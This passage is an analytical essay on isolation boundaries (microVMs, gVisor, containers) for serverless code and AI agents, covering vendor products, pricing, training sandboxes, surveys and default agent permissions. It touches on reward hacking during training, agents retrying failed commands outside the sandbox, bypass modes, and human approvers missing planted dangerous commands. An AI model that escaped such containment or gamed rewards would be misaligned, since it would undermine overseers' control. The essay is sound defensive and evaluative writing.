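Engineers who worked on V8 doubted that defences inside a process could be enough. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, last updated in 2021, reports that they were increasingly convinced that browsers had no viable alternative to putting each website in its own process. Amazon's engineers listed isolation and compatibility among the problems with language runtimes. The hosting company Fly.io, which chose Firecracker, argues in *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation* that the logic of isolation changes once a company hosts other people's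 programs.

Cloudflare replied that nobody has fixed Spectre, even with virtual machines, because new variants keep appearing. That is a fair argument that no boundary is perfectly secure, but it doesn't show that the boundaries are equally strong. In 2020, Cloudflare and outside experts could not make an attack work in production. In research done in 2024 and early 2025, Schwarzl and Pedersen's attack succeeded and extracted a login token, according to eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker*.

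Cloudflare responded by improving its detection and adding hardware protection inside the process. The processor now labels regions of memory with keys and blocks reads that use the wrong key. The company says this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Schwarzl and Pedersen report no sign that anyone had exploited the leak in the previous three years. The critics were right that the lighter boundary could fail, but there is no evidence that this failure has harmed any customer.

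Cloudflare added a stronger boundary, despite the extra memory it uses, to run customers' software that wasn't compatible with isolates. Cloudflare's *Containers at the edge* explains that the company first built its container system for a product that runs web browsers on its servers. The browser was based on Chromium, which can't run inside an isolate. The containers that Cloudflare now sells run in virtual machines.

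### Google and Microsoft

Google built Cloud Run, its service for running customers' containers on demand, on gVisor, which it had also developed. Google later added a second generation that uses a microVM with a real Linux kernel. The second generation supports more software and usually runs sustained work faster, but usually starts more slowly.

In this case, a customer concerned with performance has reason to prefer gVisor if its service starts many times an hour, and the microVM if its service is busy. Either way, the customer doesn't have to accept an ordinary container that shares a kernel with other customers' workloads.

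Microsoft already sold Hyper-V, its own virtual machine software, and uses it to separate customers' containers in services such as Azure Container Instances. Because Hyper-V was already mature, Microsoft needed less effort to provide strong isolation. For most other companies, that effort is a large part of the cost.

Customers can't tell from the container format how their code will be isolated. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) notes that Lambda, Azure Functions and Google's Cloud Run functions all accept container images. Lambda unpacks the image inside a microVM, while a company that runs the same image on its own server may rely on the shared kernel alone to isolate it.

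### Sharing an environment to save money

By default, each Lambda microVM handles one request at a time, so the customer pays for an idle machine whenever the program waits for a database. Cui (2025), in *The biggest re:Invent 2025 serverless announcements*, describes the resulting complaint that Lambda is "expensive at scale".

AWS (2025) offers Lambda Managed Instances, which run a customer's functions on servers in the customer's own account. Each environment can handle several requests at once. AWS's *Lambda Managed Instances* states that the service isolates functions with containers rather than Firecracker. AWS's *Security and permissions* warns that containers "do not provide security isolation between workloads" and tells customers to put mutually untrusted functions on separate groups of servers.

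This is close to Lambda's original arrangement, which used virtual machines to separate customers and containers to separate each customer's functions. Amazon's other customers are no less protected than before. Any extra risk falls first on the customer who chose the option, but also on that customer's users, who may not know about the choice.

Lower cost is one of the attractions, but in AWS's worked example the saving comes mainly from a discount. The example covers 100 million requests a month, each lasting a fifth of a second. The table compares its cost with that of ordinary Lambda, assuming one gigabyte of memory per function, the same type of processor and no discounts on Lambda.

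| | Monthly bill |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Lambda, in microVMs | $287 |
| Managed Instances, no commitment | $395 |
| Managed Instances, three-year commitment | $160 |

Without the three-year commitment, the lighter boundary costs more. To break even, the customer would have to fit the work into about 1,400 server-hours instead of the 2,000 that AWS estimates. If each function needed only half a gigabyte, ordinary Lambda would cost $153, which is less than even the discounted price of sharing. Sharing can save money for busy services that pack requests tightly, but containers may not be cheaper for other services.

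Customers also choose Managed Instances for compatibility. Firecracker left out GPU support to stay small, and Lambda added it in November 2026 through Managed Instances. InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Now Runs GPU Inference with 48 Concurrent Invocations* (2026) reports that up to 48 requests can share one model on a GPU. A team that needs a GPU on Lambda has to use containers, regardless of its budget or its view of the risk.

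In October 2026, AWS introduced Web Functions, which keep the microVM but let many requests share it. Customers and functions are still isolated from one another, but requests from different users of one application run side by side, so a flaw in the application may expose one user's data to another. AWS directs customers with untrusted or AI-written code to its separate MicroVMs product.

AWS's FAQ states that every Lambda environment runs in its own Firecracker microVM, which contradicts the documentation for Managed Instances. A customer who read only the FAQ could choose weaker isolation without knowing it, for reasons unrelated to cost or speed.

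### What Lambda charges for separating tenants

Even ordinary Lambda doesn't separate a customer's own users. Lambda may reuse a microVM for later requests to the same function, and data from earlier requests may still be there. Software companies that serve many clients used to solve this by creating a separate function for each client, sometimes thousands in total.

In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced a tenant isolation mode for Lambda that separates clients automatically. A company using it labels each request with the client it belongs to, and Lambda never uses one client's microVM for another. AWS publishes the price of this mode, so buyers can see exactly what a stronger boundary adds to the bill, which is rare.

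For isolation, AWS charges $0.000167 per gigabyte of memory each time Lambda creates a new environment. In AWS's example, a platform runs 10 million two-second requests a month for 1,000 clients. The basic bill is $335.34, and isolation adds $33.40, or 10%, which is about three cents a month per client.

The percentage depends on how long each environment stays in use. At AWS's standard price, the charge equals the cost of about ten seconds of running time. In the example, each environment does 100 seconds of work, so the charge adds about 10% to the computing cost. If every two-second request needed a new environment, the charge would be five times the computing cost. For a ten-minute agent session in its own environment, it would add less than 2%. Price is therefore a plausible reason to avoid the mode for brief, scattered requests but a poor one for long agent sessions.

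Customers also give up features. AWS's *Tenant isolation* warns of more cold starts, and the mode doesn't work with Managed Instances or with SnapStart and provisioned concurrency, Lambda's two main ways of avoiding cold starts. Customers can turn it on only when they create a function, so those with existing products have to create new functions and redirect their traffic. These limits on speed and setup might deter more customers than a 10% charge.

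The mode also leaves all clients' requests running with the same permissions, so if the function can read every client's records, malicious code in one client's environment may be able to read them too.

### Whether a firm running its own agents has the same reasons

Large providers had several reasons to put strong boundaries between customers. One was that a breakout on a shared server could harm many paying customers at once, and all of them could leave. Suppose a breakout would cost each of a server's 1,000 customers $50,000, or $50 million in total. If the provider bears a tenth of that through refunds, lawsuits and lost business, cutting the yearly chance of a breakout by 0.1 percentage points is worth $5,000 a year per server. For a firm that fills the same server with its own jobs and would lose $50,000, the same cut is worth $50 a year.

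The records of these decisions don't show how much weight providers gave to liability or reputation. Amazon's engineers wrote mainly about the economics of sharing machines. Agache and colleagues start from the need to put many customers on the same hardware and treat strong security as a condition of doing so. Still, Amazon used virtual machines early on, when they were expensive, which suggests that it considered containers unacceptable for separating customers from one another at almost any saving.

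A firm that runs only its own agents doesn't share its servers with strangers, and it gains less from mixing workloads because its jobs tend to be busy at the same times. Firecracker is free, but it replaces only QEMU. The firm still has to find or build software that packages programs, places microVMs on servers and restarts them when they fail. Amazon could spread the cost of that work over trillions of requests a month.

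The software that firms use to run their own serverless platforms fits this pattern. Knative, OpenFaaS and Apache OpenWhisk, all open source, package each function as a container. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) describes containers as well suited to trusted workloads but inadequate for untrusted ones. When a company's own programmers write and review the functions, containers can be a sensible choice even without cost pressure.

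The assumption behind that choice doesn't hold for agents, because the company owns the job but none of its programmers has reviewed the code. Under AWS's standard for Managed Instances, which requires functions on the same servers to trust each other, an agent with web access shouldn't share a kernel with anything valuable. A firm that adds agents to its existing container platform may never reconsider its isolation, because the platform treats an agent like any other internal job.

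The potential loss may also be much larger than $50,000. If the agent's server holds keys to the firm's production systems, one breakout could expose all its clients. The firm would have nearly as much reason as Amazon to use a strong boundary. But it could often reduce the potential loss more cheaply by moving the keys off that server, which Amazon couldn't do with its customers' code and data.

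## What agent platforms and AI labs run

Many firms will put agents on the container platform they already have. Firms that buy a product made for agents usually get stronger isolation, because most commercial sandboxes run each job in its own virtual machine or behind a user-space kernel.

### Sandboxes for sale

| Product | Boundary around each sandbox | Options and limits | Who describes it, and when |
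|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker microVM | Sessions last up to 8 hours | AWS, 2026 |
| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | MicroVM, if the customer opts in | A second mode also keeps out the server's administrators | AWS and trade press, November 2026 |
| Cloudflare Sandbox SDK | Container inside a virtual machine | Isolates are a separate product | Cloudflare, August 2026 |
| Daytona | Container or virtual machine | Other accounts disagree | Daytona, undated |
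| Docker Sandboxes | Virtual machine | GPU access is experimental | Docker, undated; trade press, September 2026 |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | No GPUs | Competitors, undated |
| Fly.io Sprites | Firecracker microVM | No GPUs | Competitor, undated |
| GKE Agent Sandbox (Google) | gVisor or a small virtual machine | Works with either | Trade press, undated |
| Modal | gVisor | Wide choice of GPUs | Personal blog, undated |
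| Vercel Sandbox | Firecracker microVM | No GPUs | Competitor, undated |

Docker popularized containers, but it runs agents in virtual machines. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* explains how to attach a GPU to a sandbox's virtual machine. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker's hosted sandboxes also use microVMs.

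With Lambda MicroVMs, AWS entered a market that startups such as E2B and Daytona had been serving (Noqta, 2026). AWS pitches the product on strong isolation, convenience and price, promising the security of a virtual machine with "no clusters to manage, no idle capacity to pay for". IBM's cloud technology chief told The Stack that IBM uses Kata Containers in some services because it is "running untrusted code in a deeply multitenant service environment".

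Two smaller hosts, boxd and Unikraft, advertise both speed and strong isolation, which shows that they expect customers to want both. boxd says that "the trade-off you'd expect, slow VM startup, is gone", and gives a boot time of under 10 milliseconds. Unikraft gives a similar figure and adds a second microVM that filters each sandbox's outgoing traffic and holds its keys. Both boot times are the companies' own figures.

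Several hosts also promise that idle sandboxes will cost customers little or nothing. Cloudflare now charges for active processor time, according to its *Unlocking agentic AI*, and Unikraft suspends idle microVMs and restores them on demand. Suspension could remove much of the density penalty. Going by *AgentCgroup*, a microVM suspended whenever its coding agent wasn't running tools would occupy memory only about a fifth of the time, which would roughly cancel DeepSeek's fourfold density gap. That is a best case, because suspending a machine takes time and a host could suspend containers too.

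Needing a GPU pushes some buyers away from Firecracker, whatever their budget. Northflank, a competing host, points out that E2B, Vercel Sandbox and Fly.io Sprites can't offer GPUs because all three use Firecracker. E2B's *Account, billing & limits* confirms that its sandboxes have only CPUs. Modal, which CodeNote's *Sandbox Services Compared* lists as using gVisor, rents out GPUs from the older T4 to the B200. Northflank uses Kata Containers, which can run on virtual machine monitors that support GPUs. A buyer who needs a GPU can still get stronger isolation than an ordinary container provides, but has fewer hosts to choose from.

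Published descriptions of Daytona show how hard it can be to check a host's isolation. Novita's *AI Agent Sandbox Evaluation Guide* describes Daytona's managed service as isolated at the virtual machine level, while *AI Agent Code Execution Sandboxes on GPU Cloud* (Mitrasish, 2026) describes Daytona's approach as gVisor. Daytona's own documentation covers both containers and virtual machines. The accounts may refer to different products or dates, but if writers at companies in the same business describe Daytona's isolation differently, an ordinary customer could easily buy weaker isolation than expected.

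At least one company, Trickest, chose to give up speed for stronger isolation. In *Why We Built a Slower Sandbox*, it says it gives each managed sandbox a whole rented server instance because "a guest compromise must not hand it another sandbox on the same OS". It also cites recent incidents as a reason for the design.

This catalogue probably makes isolation across the market look stronger than it is. A host has more reason to advertise a microVM than a shared kernel, and a company that rents out ordinary containers can call them sandboxes.

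### Firms that run their own agents

Fly.io's *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation* reports, based on its author's consulting work for technology companies, that the most common isolation mechanism was "nothing". Isolation could be expensive, and security teams were short of resources. Most services also had their servers to themselves, so there was nothing to isolate them from, but that justification doesn't hold for agents.

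Large firms often run their software on Kubernetes, which groups containers into units called pods. Pods on the same server normally share its kernel. Companies using EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, could use Kata Containers to run each pod in its own virtual machine, but AWS's instructions called for bare-metal servers. This stronger isolation was therefore more expensive, and it was harder to set up because Kata had to be installed and maintained.

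Nitro Sandboxes reduce both obstacles. AWS says they give each container, pod or task the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine. They launched on 9 November, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). A customer adds one line to a pod's settings and keeps the same images and deployment tools. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports no charge beyond the servers and any management fees the customer already pays. The new virtual machine runs beside the customer's rented server, which avoids the slowdown of nesting it inside.

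The feature can still raise a customer's bill. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists three limits from AWS's documentation: no direct GPU access, at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and half the compute on servers with simultaneous multithreading (the general name for hyper-threading).

A job that keeps its processors busy might therefore need twice as many. At Amazon's rate of about 5 cents per vCPU-hour, that would add about 5 cents for each vCPU-hour the job originally needed. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would lose much less. Some Amazon servers, including those with its Arm-based Graviton chips, don't use this kind of multithreading, so a customer whose software runs on them could avoid the loss.

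The density limit affects only small sandboxes. A server with 96 virtual processors and 192 gibibytes of memory could hold at most 480 sandboxes, which leaves 0.4 gibibytes for each. With larger sandboxes, the server would run out of memory before it reached the limit, unless the operator could overcommit memory.

AWS still leaves the feature off by default, probably because of these limits. Turning it on for everyone would cut off direct GPU access and could halve the computing power of busy services, including many that run only trusted code. Cross points out that it also would not restrict an agent's network access.

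Other clouds offer similar additions to an ordinary cluster. The Stack reports that Microsoft's Azure uses Kata to isolate selected pods, and that Google's Agent Sandbox works with either Kata or gVisor. AWS Labs publishes a design that runs untrusted agent code under gVisor, but it needs a separate pool of servers with gVisor installed. Google also promotes its product's speed. *GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds* (Cross, 2026) reports that the wait for a first command fell from 45–85 seconds to 1–9 seconds in Google's benchmarks, and that the French lab Mistral AI uses the product in production.

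Adoption of Nitro Sandboxes could help distinguish cost from habit as causes of weak isolation. Low adoption would be more informative than high adoption, because the feature made microVMs both cheaper and easier to use. If teams whose agents are mostly idle and need no GPU don't add the line that enables it, neither running cost nor setup effort explains their choice well. More likely reasons would be habit, not knowing about the option, or a belief that they have little to lose.

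### The case of the 50-millisecond script

Some developers want lighter isolation because their agents run many very short commands. Wang and Zheng make this case in *Sandlock*, using a 50-millisecond Python script as an example. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which makes Sandlock. The tool restricts each command with operating-system rules and doesn't need administrator rights or a packaged image.

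Wang and Zheng give startup times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. Suppose an agent runs 30 short commands a minute. A new sandbox for each command would take up this much of every minute:

| Sandbox | Startup time per minute |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 0.2 seconds |
| Firecracker | 3 seconds |
| gVisor | 6 seconds |
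| Docker | 9 seconds |

By these figures, a team that left Docker to save time could choose a stronger boundary, Firecracker, and still cut the delay by two-thirds.

Keeping one sandbox for the whole session would avoid nearly all of this delay. The better reason to create a new sandbox for each command is that each command can have different permissions. For example, installing a package needs the network, but running the tests afterwards may not. In a session-long sandbox with fixed rules, both would have network access.

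Sandlock can also allow one kind of web request to a site while blocking another. It can connect two commands so that one reads private data without network access and the other uses the network without seeing the original file. In the earlier failing-test job, limits like these might prevent more harm than a stronger compute boundary.

The rules do not protect against kernel flaws. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the attacks they aim to stop, and their ten tests check only whether the rules block what they should. For hostile code from many customers, Wang and Zheng conclude that "a microVM remains the right answer".

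A team could combine the two protections by starting one microVM for the session and running Sandlock inside it for each command, provided the guest kernel is Linux 6.12 or newer. The microVM's startup delay would occur once per session, and Sandlock would add about 6 milliseconds to each command. Used alone, Sandlock clearly improves isolation on a developer's laptop where the agent would otherwise run with the user's full rights, but it would weaken isolation if it replaced a microVM on a server shared by strangers.

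AWS presents microVMs as suitable even for jobs that last milliseconds or seconds, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Frames Cloud Infrastructure Around Short-Lived AI Agent Workloads* (2026). That seems optimistic for a 50-millisecond script, since Alchemy measured waits of about three seconds.

### Training without containers

Training a coding agent can require hundreds of sandboxes at once, and some researchers have dropped containers to make this easier. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each task a private directory on the training machine. Linux's chroot command makes that directory look like the root of the file system, so processes inside can't reach files outside it. A separate mount namespace gives each task its own set of attached directories.

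The system saves space by storing only a project's code and its Python packages, rather than a copy of an operating system for each task. For SWE-smith, a set of about 50,000 tasks, it used 13.5 gigabytes, about 5% of the 295 gigabytes that containers used. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it used 89 gigabytes, or 15% of the 605 that containers used.

In the main training experiment, with 128 sandboxes at once, preparing a sandbox took about 24 seconds instead of 89. The advantage depended on the load:

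| Sandboxes and training machines | Preparation, containers | Preparation, SWE-MiniSandbox | Whole rollout, containers | Whole rollout, SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 on one | 67 s | 11 s | 350 s | 228 s |
| 128 on one | 87 s | 20 s | 361 s | 236 s |
| 256 on one | 124 s | 116 s | 431 s | 551 s |
| 256 on two | 114 s | 21 s | 416 s | 259 s |

With 256 sandboxes on one machine, the savings in preparation time nearly disappeared, and whole rollouts took 28% longer than with containers. A team would need a second machine to save time at that scale.

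The time saved was worth more than the storage saved. At 8 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical cloud price, the space saved on SWE-smith is worth about $23 a month. In the experiment with the smallest model, the average rollout time fell from 367 to 273 seconds. If each of the 100 training steps finished 94 seconds sooner, the run would end 2.6 hours earlier, saving roughly $420 on eight GPUs at about $20 an hour each.

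Yuan and colleagues promise these savings "without sacrificing isolation". They report that models trained in the new system score about as well as models trained in containers, and that the two systems nearly always give the same result when checking whether a model's fix works. Those results show that tasks don't interfere with one another's outcomes, which a fair experiment requires. But the study includes no attempted escapes, so it doesn't show that a sandbox would stop code from breaking out.

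The paper's limitations section contradicts the promise. It describes the boundary as lighter than a container's and "less suitable for running untrusted or potentially malicious code", which almost by definition includes code that a model has just written.

Some details weaken the boundary further. The system attaches directories such as /root and /dev inside each sandbox. On Linux, /root is the administrator's home directory and may hold keys, and /dev provides access to hardware. If these are the machine's real directories, model-written code might be able to read or change things that a container would hide. Because the system needs no separate container server, this code also runs on the same machines that train the model, so an escape could reach the model's weights and the code that grades the model.

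The speed gain may not have required a lighter isolation boundary. Docker can start a container in under a second, so most of the 89 seconds probably came from work such as copying files and from 128 sandboxes competing for 32 processor cores. Readie saved time on package setup while keeping gVisor. Yuan and colleagues combined caching with a lighter boundary and did not measure how much time caching alone would have saved.

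Permissions were a motive for SWE-MiniSandbox, along with speed and storage. Many researchers use shared university computers on which they aren't allowed to manage containers. Without SWE-MiniSandbox, they may have to run the code with no sandbox or give up the experiment. The stakes were also fairly low, since the experiments trained small models to fix bugs in public software. Some of SWE-MiniSandbox's developers work at Ant Group, which uses gVisor for many of its applications, so the same company can accept weaker isolation for research than for production.

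### A lab that moved from gVisor to microVMs

A much larger training project moved the other way. The AI company Reflection released Beam, a model for coding and other agent work, in November 2026. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 GPUs, with more than 100 million rollouts. The sandboxes ran on more than 20 clusters across two cloud providers.

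Reflection initially isolated every sandbox with gVisor. This caused problems for more complicated tasks, especially those that run several containers in one sandbox, where the agent works in one container and uses services in the others that it isn't supposed to alter. A growing number of tasks, including some from outside benchmarks that Reflection considered a high priority, ran into Linux features that gVisor lacked or subtle differences in its behaviour. Reflection moved the affected tasks to Kata Containers with the Cloud Hypervisor virtual machine monitor, which gave each of their sandboxes a real Linux kernel inside a microVM.

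Reflection gives compatibility as the reason for the change and doesn't claim that gVisor was insecure. The change probably strengthened isolation a little, although both options put a second kernel between the agent and the host. Tencent kept gVisor and fixed the problems it found. A smaller team without the engineers for that work might have gone back to ordinary containers, so the same compatibility problem can lead to stronger or weaker isolation.

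Running cost would have been a poor reason for Reflection to avoid microVMs. At $20 an hour per GPU, four weeks on 10,500 GPUs would cost about $141 million. At an extra 0.3 to 3.4 cents per rollout, the range estimated earlier from DeepSeek's densities, microVMs would have added $0.3–3.4 million over 100 million rollouts. That is at most 2.4% of the GPU bill, even if every task had run in a microVM instead of a plain container.

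Reflection controls network traffic separately from the compute boundary. A component attached to each sandbox checks every connection, and works the same way for gVisor and microVMs. It can redirect package downloads to internal copies and block other sites. The company wants to avoid harming outside systems and to stop reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. This gives an AI lab a commercial reason to restrict network access, because a model that finds the answers online produces bad training data.

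### Which way isolation is moving

Hosts that serve many customers seem to be moving toward stronger isolation. Docker and AWS have both released microVM products for agents, and smaller hosts compete to start virtual machines faster. The lemons problem hasn't driven strong products out, perhaps because "microVM" is an easy claim to advertise and compare, though the problem could still affect patching and configuration. Some pressure toward lighter boundaries remains. For example, AWS offers containers to customers who want to share environments between requests.

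For firms that run their own agents, product documents show that stronger isolation is becoming cheaper and easier to use, but a shared kernel is still the default. A firm that adds agents to its existing cluster without changing the isolation takes on more risk, even if it faces no price pressure.

The clearest cases of weaker isolation for better performance come from research training. SWE-MiniSandbox gave up containers to save time and space, and BunshinRL chose containers partly to save memory. Compatibility mattered more for Amazon's Sandman and Reflection's Beam, but it led them to opposite choices. Four projects are too few to establish a trend, and labs that don't publish their designs may choose differently.

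Vendors' documents also don't show how many customers use each option. CodeNote reports that Modal can scale to more than 50,000 sandboxes at once, and Noqta reports that Firecracker supports more than 15 trillion Lambda requests a month. The Modal figure is a capacity, and the Lambda figure mostly counts requests to ordinary functions that got a microVM by default, so neither measures what customers pick when offered a choice. AWS could provide much better evidence by publishing the share of EKS agent pods with Nitro Sandboxes turned on.

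## What developers do: surveys, usage data and default settings

Evidence about how people choose to isolate agents is better for agents on developers' own computers than for agents in the cloud. Agent makers record how their users set permissions, and researchers can ask the users directly. Running costs should matter less for these local agents than for a large fleet, because many local sandboxes are free and run on a machine the developer already owns. If many developers still don't use a sandbox, running costs are probably not the reason.

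More and more people face this choice. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents to an April survey said they used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025.

### A small survey of agent users

Before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

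Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis calls the results an informal signal and thinks real adoption is probably well below 38.2%, because the sample leans towards people who care about security. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

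It's also unclear who counts as a sandbox user. Seven of the 35 people who had "never" used one said that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Counting them would raise the share with some isolation to 49%. But 59 of the 68 agent users used Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may not have had a sandbox running.

Respondents could give more than one answer to the questions about reasons and difficulties.

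| Reason for never using a sandbox | Number out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 (60%) |
| Not aware of any good options | 11 (31.4%) |
| Security benefit not worth the effort | 9 (25.7%) |
| Agent's built-in sandbox is enough | 7 (20%) |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 (11.4%) |

The 21 people who had never considered a sandbox hadn't compared its price with its benefit, so a lower price would probably have made no difference to them. The published reasons don't include price or speed, but this is weak evidence that they don't matter, because most questions offered ready-made answers, which steer people, and the published table omits answers given by only one person.

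The 33 current and former users did have a chance to complain about speed.

| Difficulty with a sandbox | Number out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Getting ports, localhost or networking to work | 8 |
| Setting up the shell, tools and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host is hard or slow | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes is confusing | 5 |
| Installation is too hard | 5 |
| It is slow, or slows down the machine | 4 |
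| It crashes or breaks | 3 |
| Wrong operating system inside | 3 |
| Usual tools don't work inside | 2 |

Only four people called the sandbox slow. Some of the seven who had trouble sharing files may also have meant that it was slow, so at most a third of the group complained about speed. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Six of the seven who had quit said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

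Those who did use a sandbox often chose a strong one. Twelve said they used Docker Sandboxes, which run in microVMs, though some of them may have meant ordinary Docker containers. Nine used a full virtual machine, and seven used Nono, a lighter tool based on operating-system rules. There is little sign here that people chose a lighter sandbox to gain speed, and the larger divide was between those who used a sandbox and those who didn't.

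### The same boundary with more or less work

Prasakis also tested how much work different sandboxes require, using 23 tasks based on the survey's main complaints. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each supported 19 of the tasks, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each supported 12. All five are free and use microVMs, so neither price nor the type of boundary explains the difference in support.

The lack of some features would interrupt ordinary work. In Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, the developer has to name any network ports before the sandbox starts. If the agent launches a web server mid-job, the developer has to restart the sandbox to open it in a browser. In Docker Sandboxes, giving the agent a file from outside the project means opening a second terminal, remembering the sandbox's name and typing a copy command. VibeBox didn't work at all on two Macs, despite what Prasakis describes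 as significant effort.

Prasakis chose the tasks and built one of the two winners, so the scores aren't a neutral ranking. But they show that setup effort can vary widely while isolation strength stays about the same.

SideKernel saves its users some of this effort by relaxing other protections. It automatically gives the agent access to the current folder and forwards any port that a program opens in the sandbox to the host. Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this port forwarding to expose a harmful service to the host. A team can therefore give up some protection for convenience and still truthfully say it uses a microVM.

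### What agents do unless told otherwise

Users who have never considered a sandbox get the default isolation settings that the agent's maker chose. The table compares these defaults for the two most common coding agents in Prasakis's survey and for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On, with writing limited to the workspace | Off |
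| Network access for commands | Open; with the sandbox on, new domains need approval | Off | Open; with the sandbox on, none |
| Who approves risky actions | An automated check on most individual and team plans | The user | Nobody |
| Removing the protection | Start in bypass mode | One flag, `--yolo`, removes both sandbox and approvals | Nothing to remove |
| Date of documentation | August–October 2026 | June–September 2026 | May–July 2026 |

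The Claude Code column uses Anthropic's sandboxing guide, and the Codex column uses OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The OpenClaw column uses OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* and *Exec approvals*. *Exec approvals* calls running host commands without approval "the default host behavior". Other agents, such as Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor, may have different defaults.

Codex has the most protective defaults of the three, but a user can turn off all of these protections with one word on the command line. The desktop app makes this slightly harder because users must enable full access in the settings before it appears in the menu, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide.

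Turning protection on can take much more work than turning it off. On a Mac, a Claude Code user types `/sandbox` and picks a mode. On Linux, the user may first need to install two packages, and on Ubuntu 24.04 and later must also change a system security policy. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can configure it not to start in that case, but a developer who doesn't know about that setting could enable the sandbox and still have no isolation.

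OpenClaw's sandbox takes more work to set up. Users have to build a container image before it will run, and the standard image lacks Node, which many web projects need. The sandbox also starts with no network access, a read-only file system and no administrator rights. Anyone who wants a setup command to install packages has to remove all three protections or build a custom image. These steps require time and knowledge but no extra spending on computers.

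A vendor's running costs don't explain these defaults either. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex run on the customer's machine, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI pays for computing when a user turns one on. OpenClaw's users also run Docker on their own machines. Vendors more likely worry that a sandbox will break customers' work. In *Codex Desktop Full access enabled*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user who had granted full access reported that new chats still started without a network connection and that tasks were failing. This is only an anecdote, but a vendor loses goodwill when a default produces many such complaints.

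Some organisations take the choice away from their developers. OpenAI requires its own engineers to run Codex inside the sandbox, so they can't select full access. The consultancy Thoughtworks similarly calls sandboxing "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement" in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), and rates the practice "Trial", one step below its strongest recommendation.

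### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code's main safeguard for new users was to ask permission before most commands and changes, with exceptions for a few safe ones such as `echo`. Almost all such requests are safe to approve, which makes approval fatigue likely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do read what they are approving when the decision is less routine.

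The same article describes an experiment that tested their attention more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

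The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Part of the decline could also come from testers who clicked quickly reaching their fiftieth request sooner. Even with these caveats, 13.6% does not look like a reliable safeguard.

The result considerably weakens the case for approval prompts. In the earlier example, a developer spent nearly 35 hours a year on approvals to remove a 1% yearly chance of disaster, which was worthwhile only if the disaster would set the developer back at least about 3,500 hours of work. If the developer catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, that threshold rises to about 25,500 hours.

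Many users choose not to spend time approving an agent's actions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed a whole programming language, such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can do almost anything with a Python script.

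Permission habits also loosen with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. The study interprets this as growing trust, but adds that some users may have been changing a default they disliked. It covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published in February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged more than four a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give agents more autonomy from the start.

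People who approve everything may still run the agent in isolation. Anthropic tells people to use bypass mode only inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. Its usage figures don't separate those who follow this advice from those who don't, so the share of unprotected sessions could be well below 25%.

Rules written to avoid approval prompts can also weaken a sandbox that the user turns on later. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but in manual mode an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. If a developer once allowed all Python commands, a script could therefore run outside the sandbox without an approval prompt. Administrators and users can disable these retries.

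### When isolation saves time

OpenAI and Anthropic both present sandboxes partly as a way to reduce approval fatigue, because a user who has limited what commands can reach no longer needs to check each one. OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes this argument for Codex, which runs routine commands in the workspace without asking. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use.

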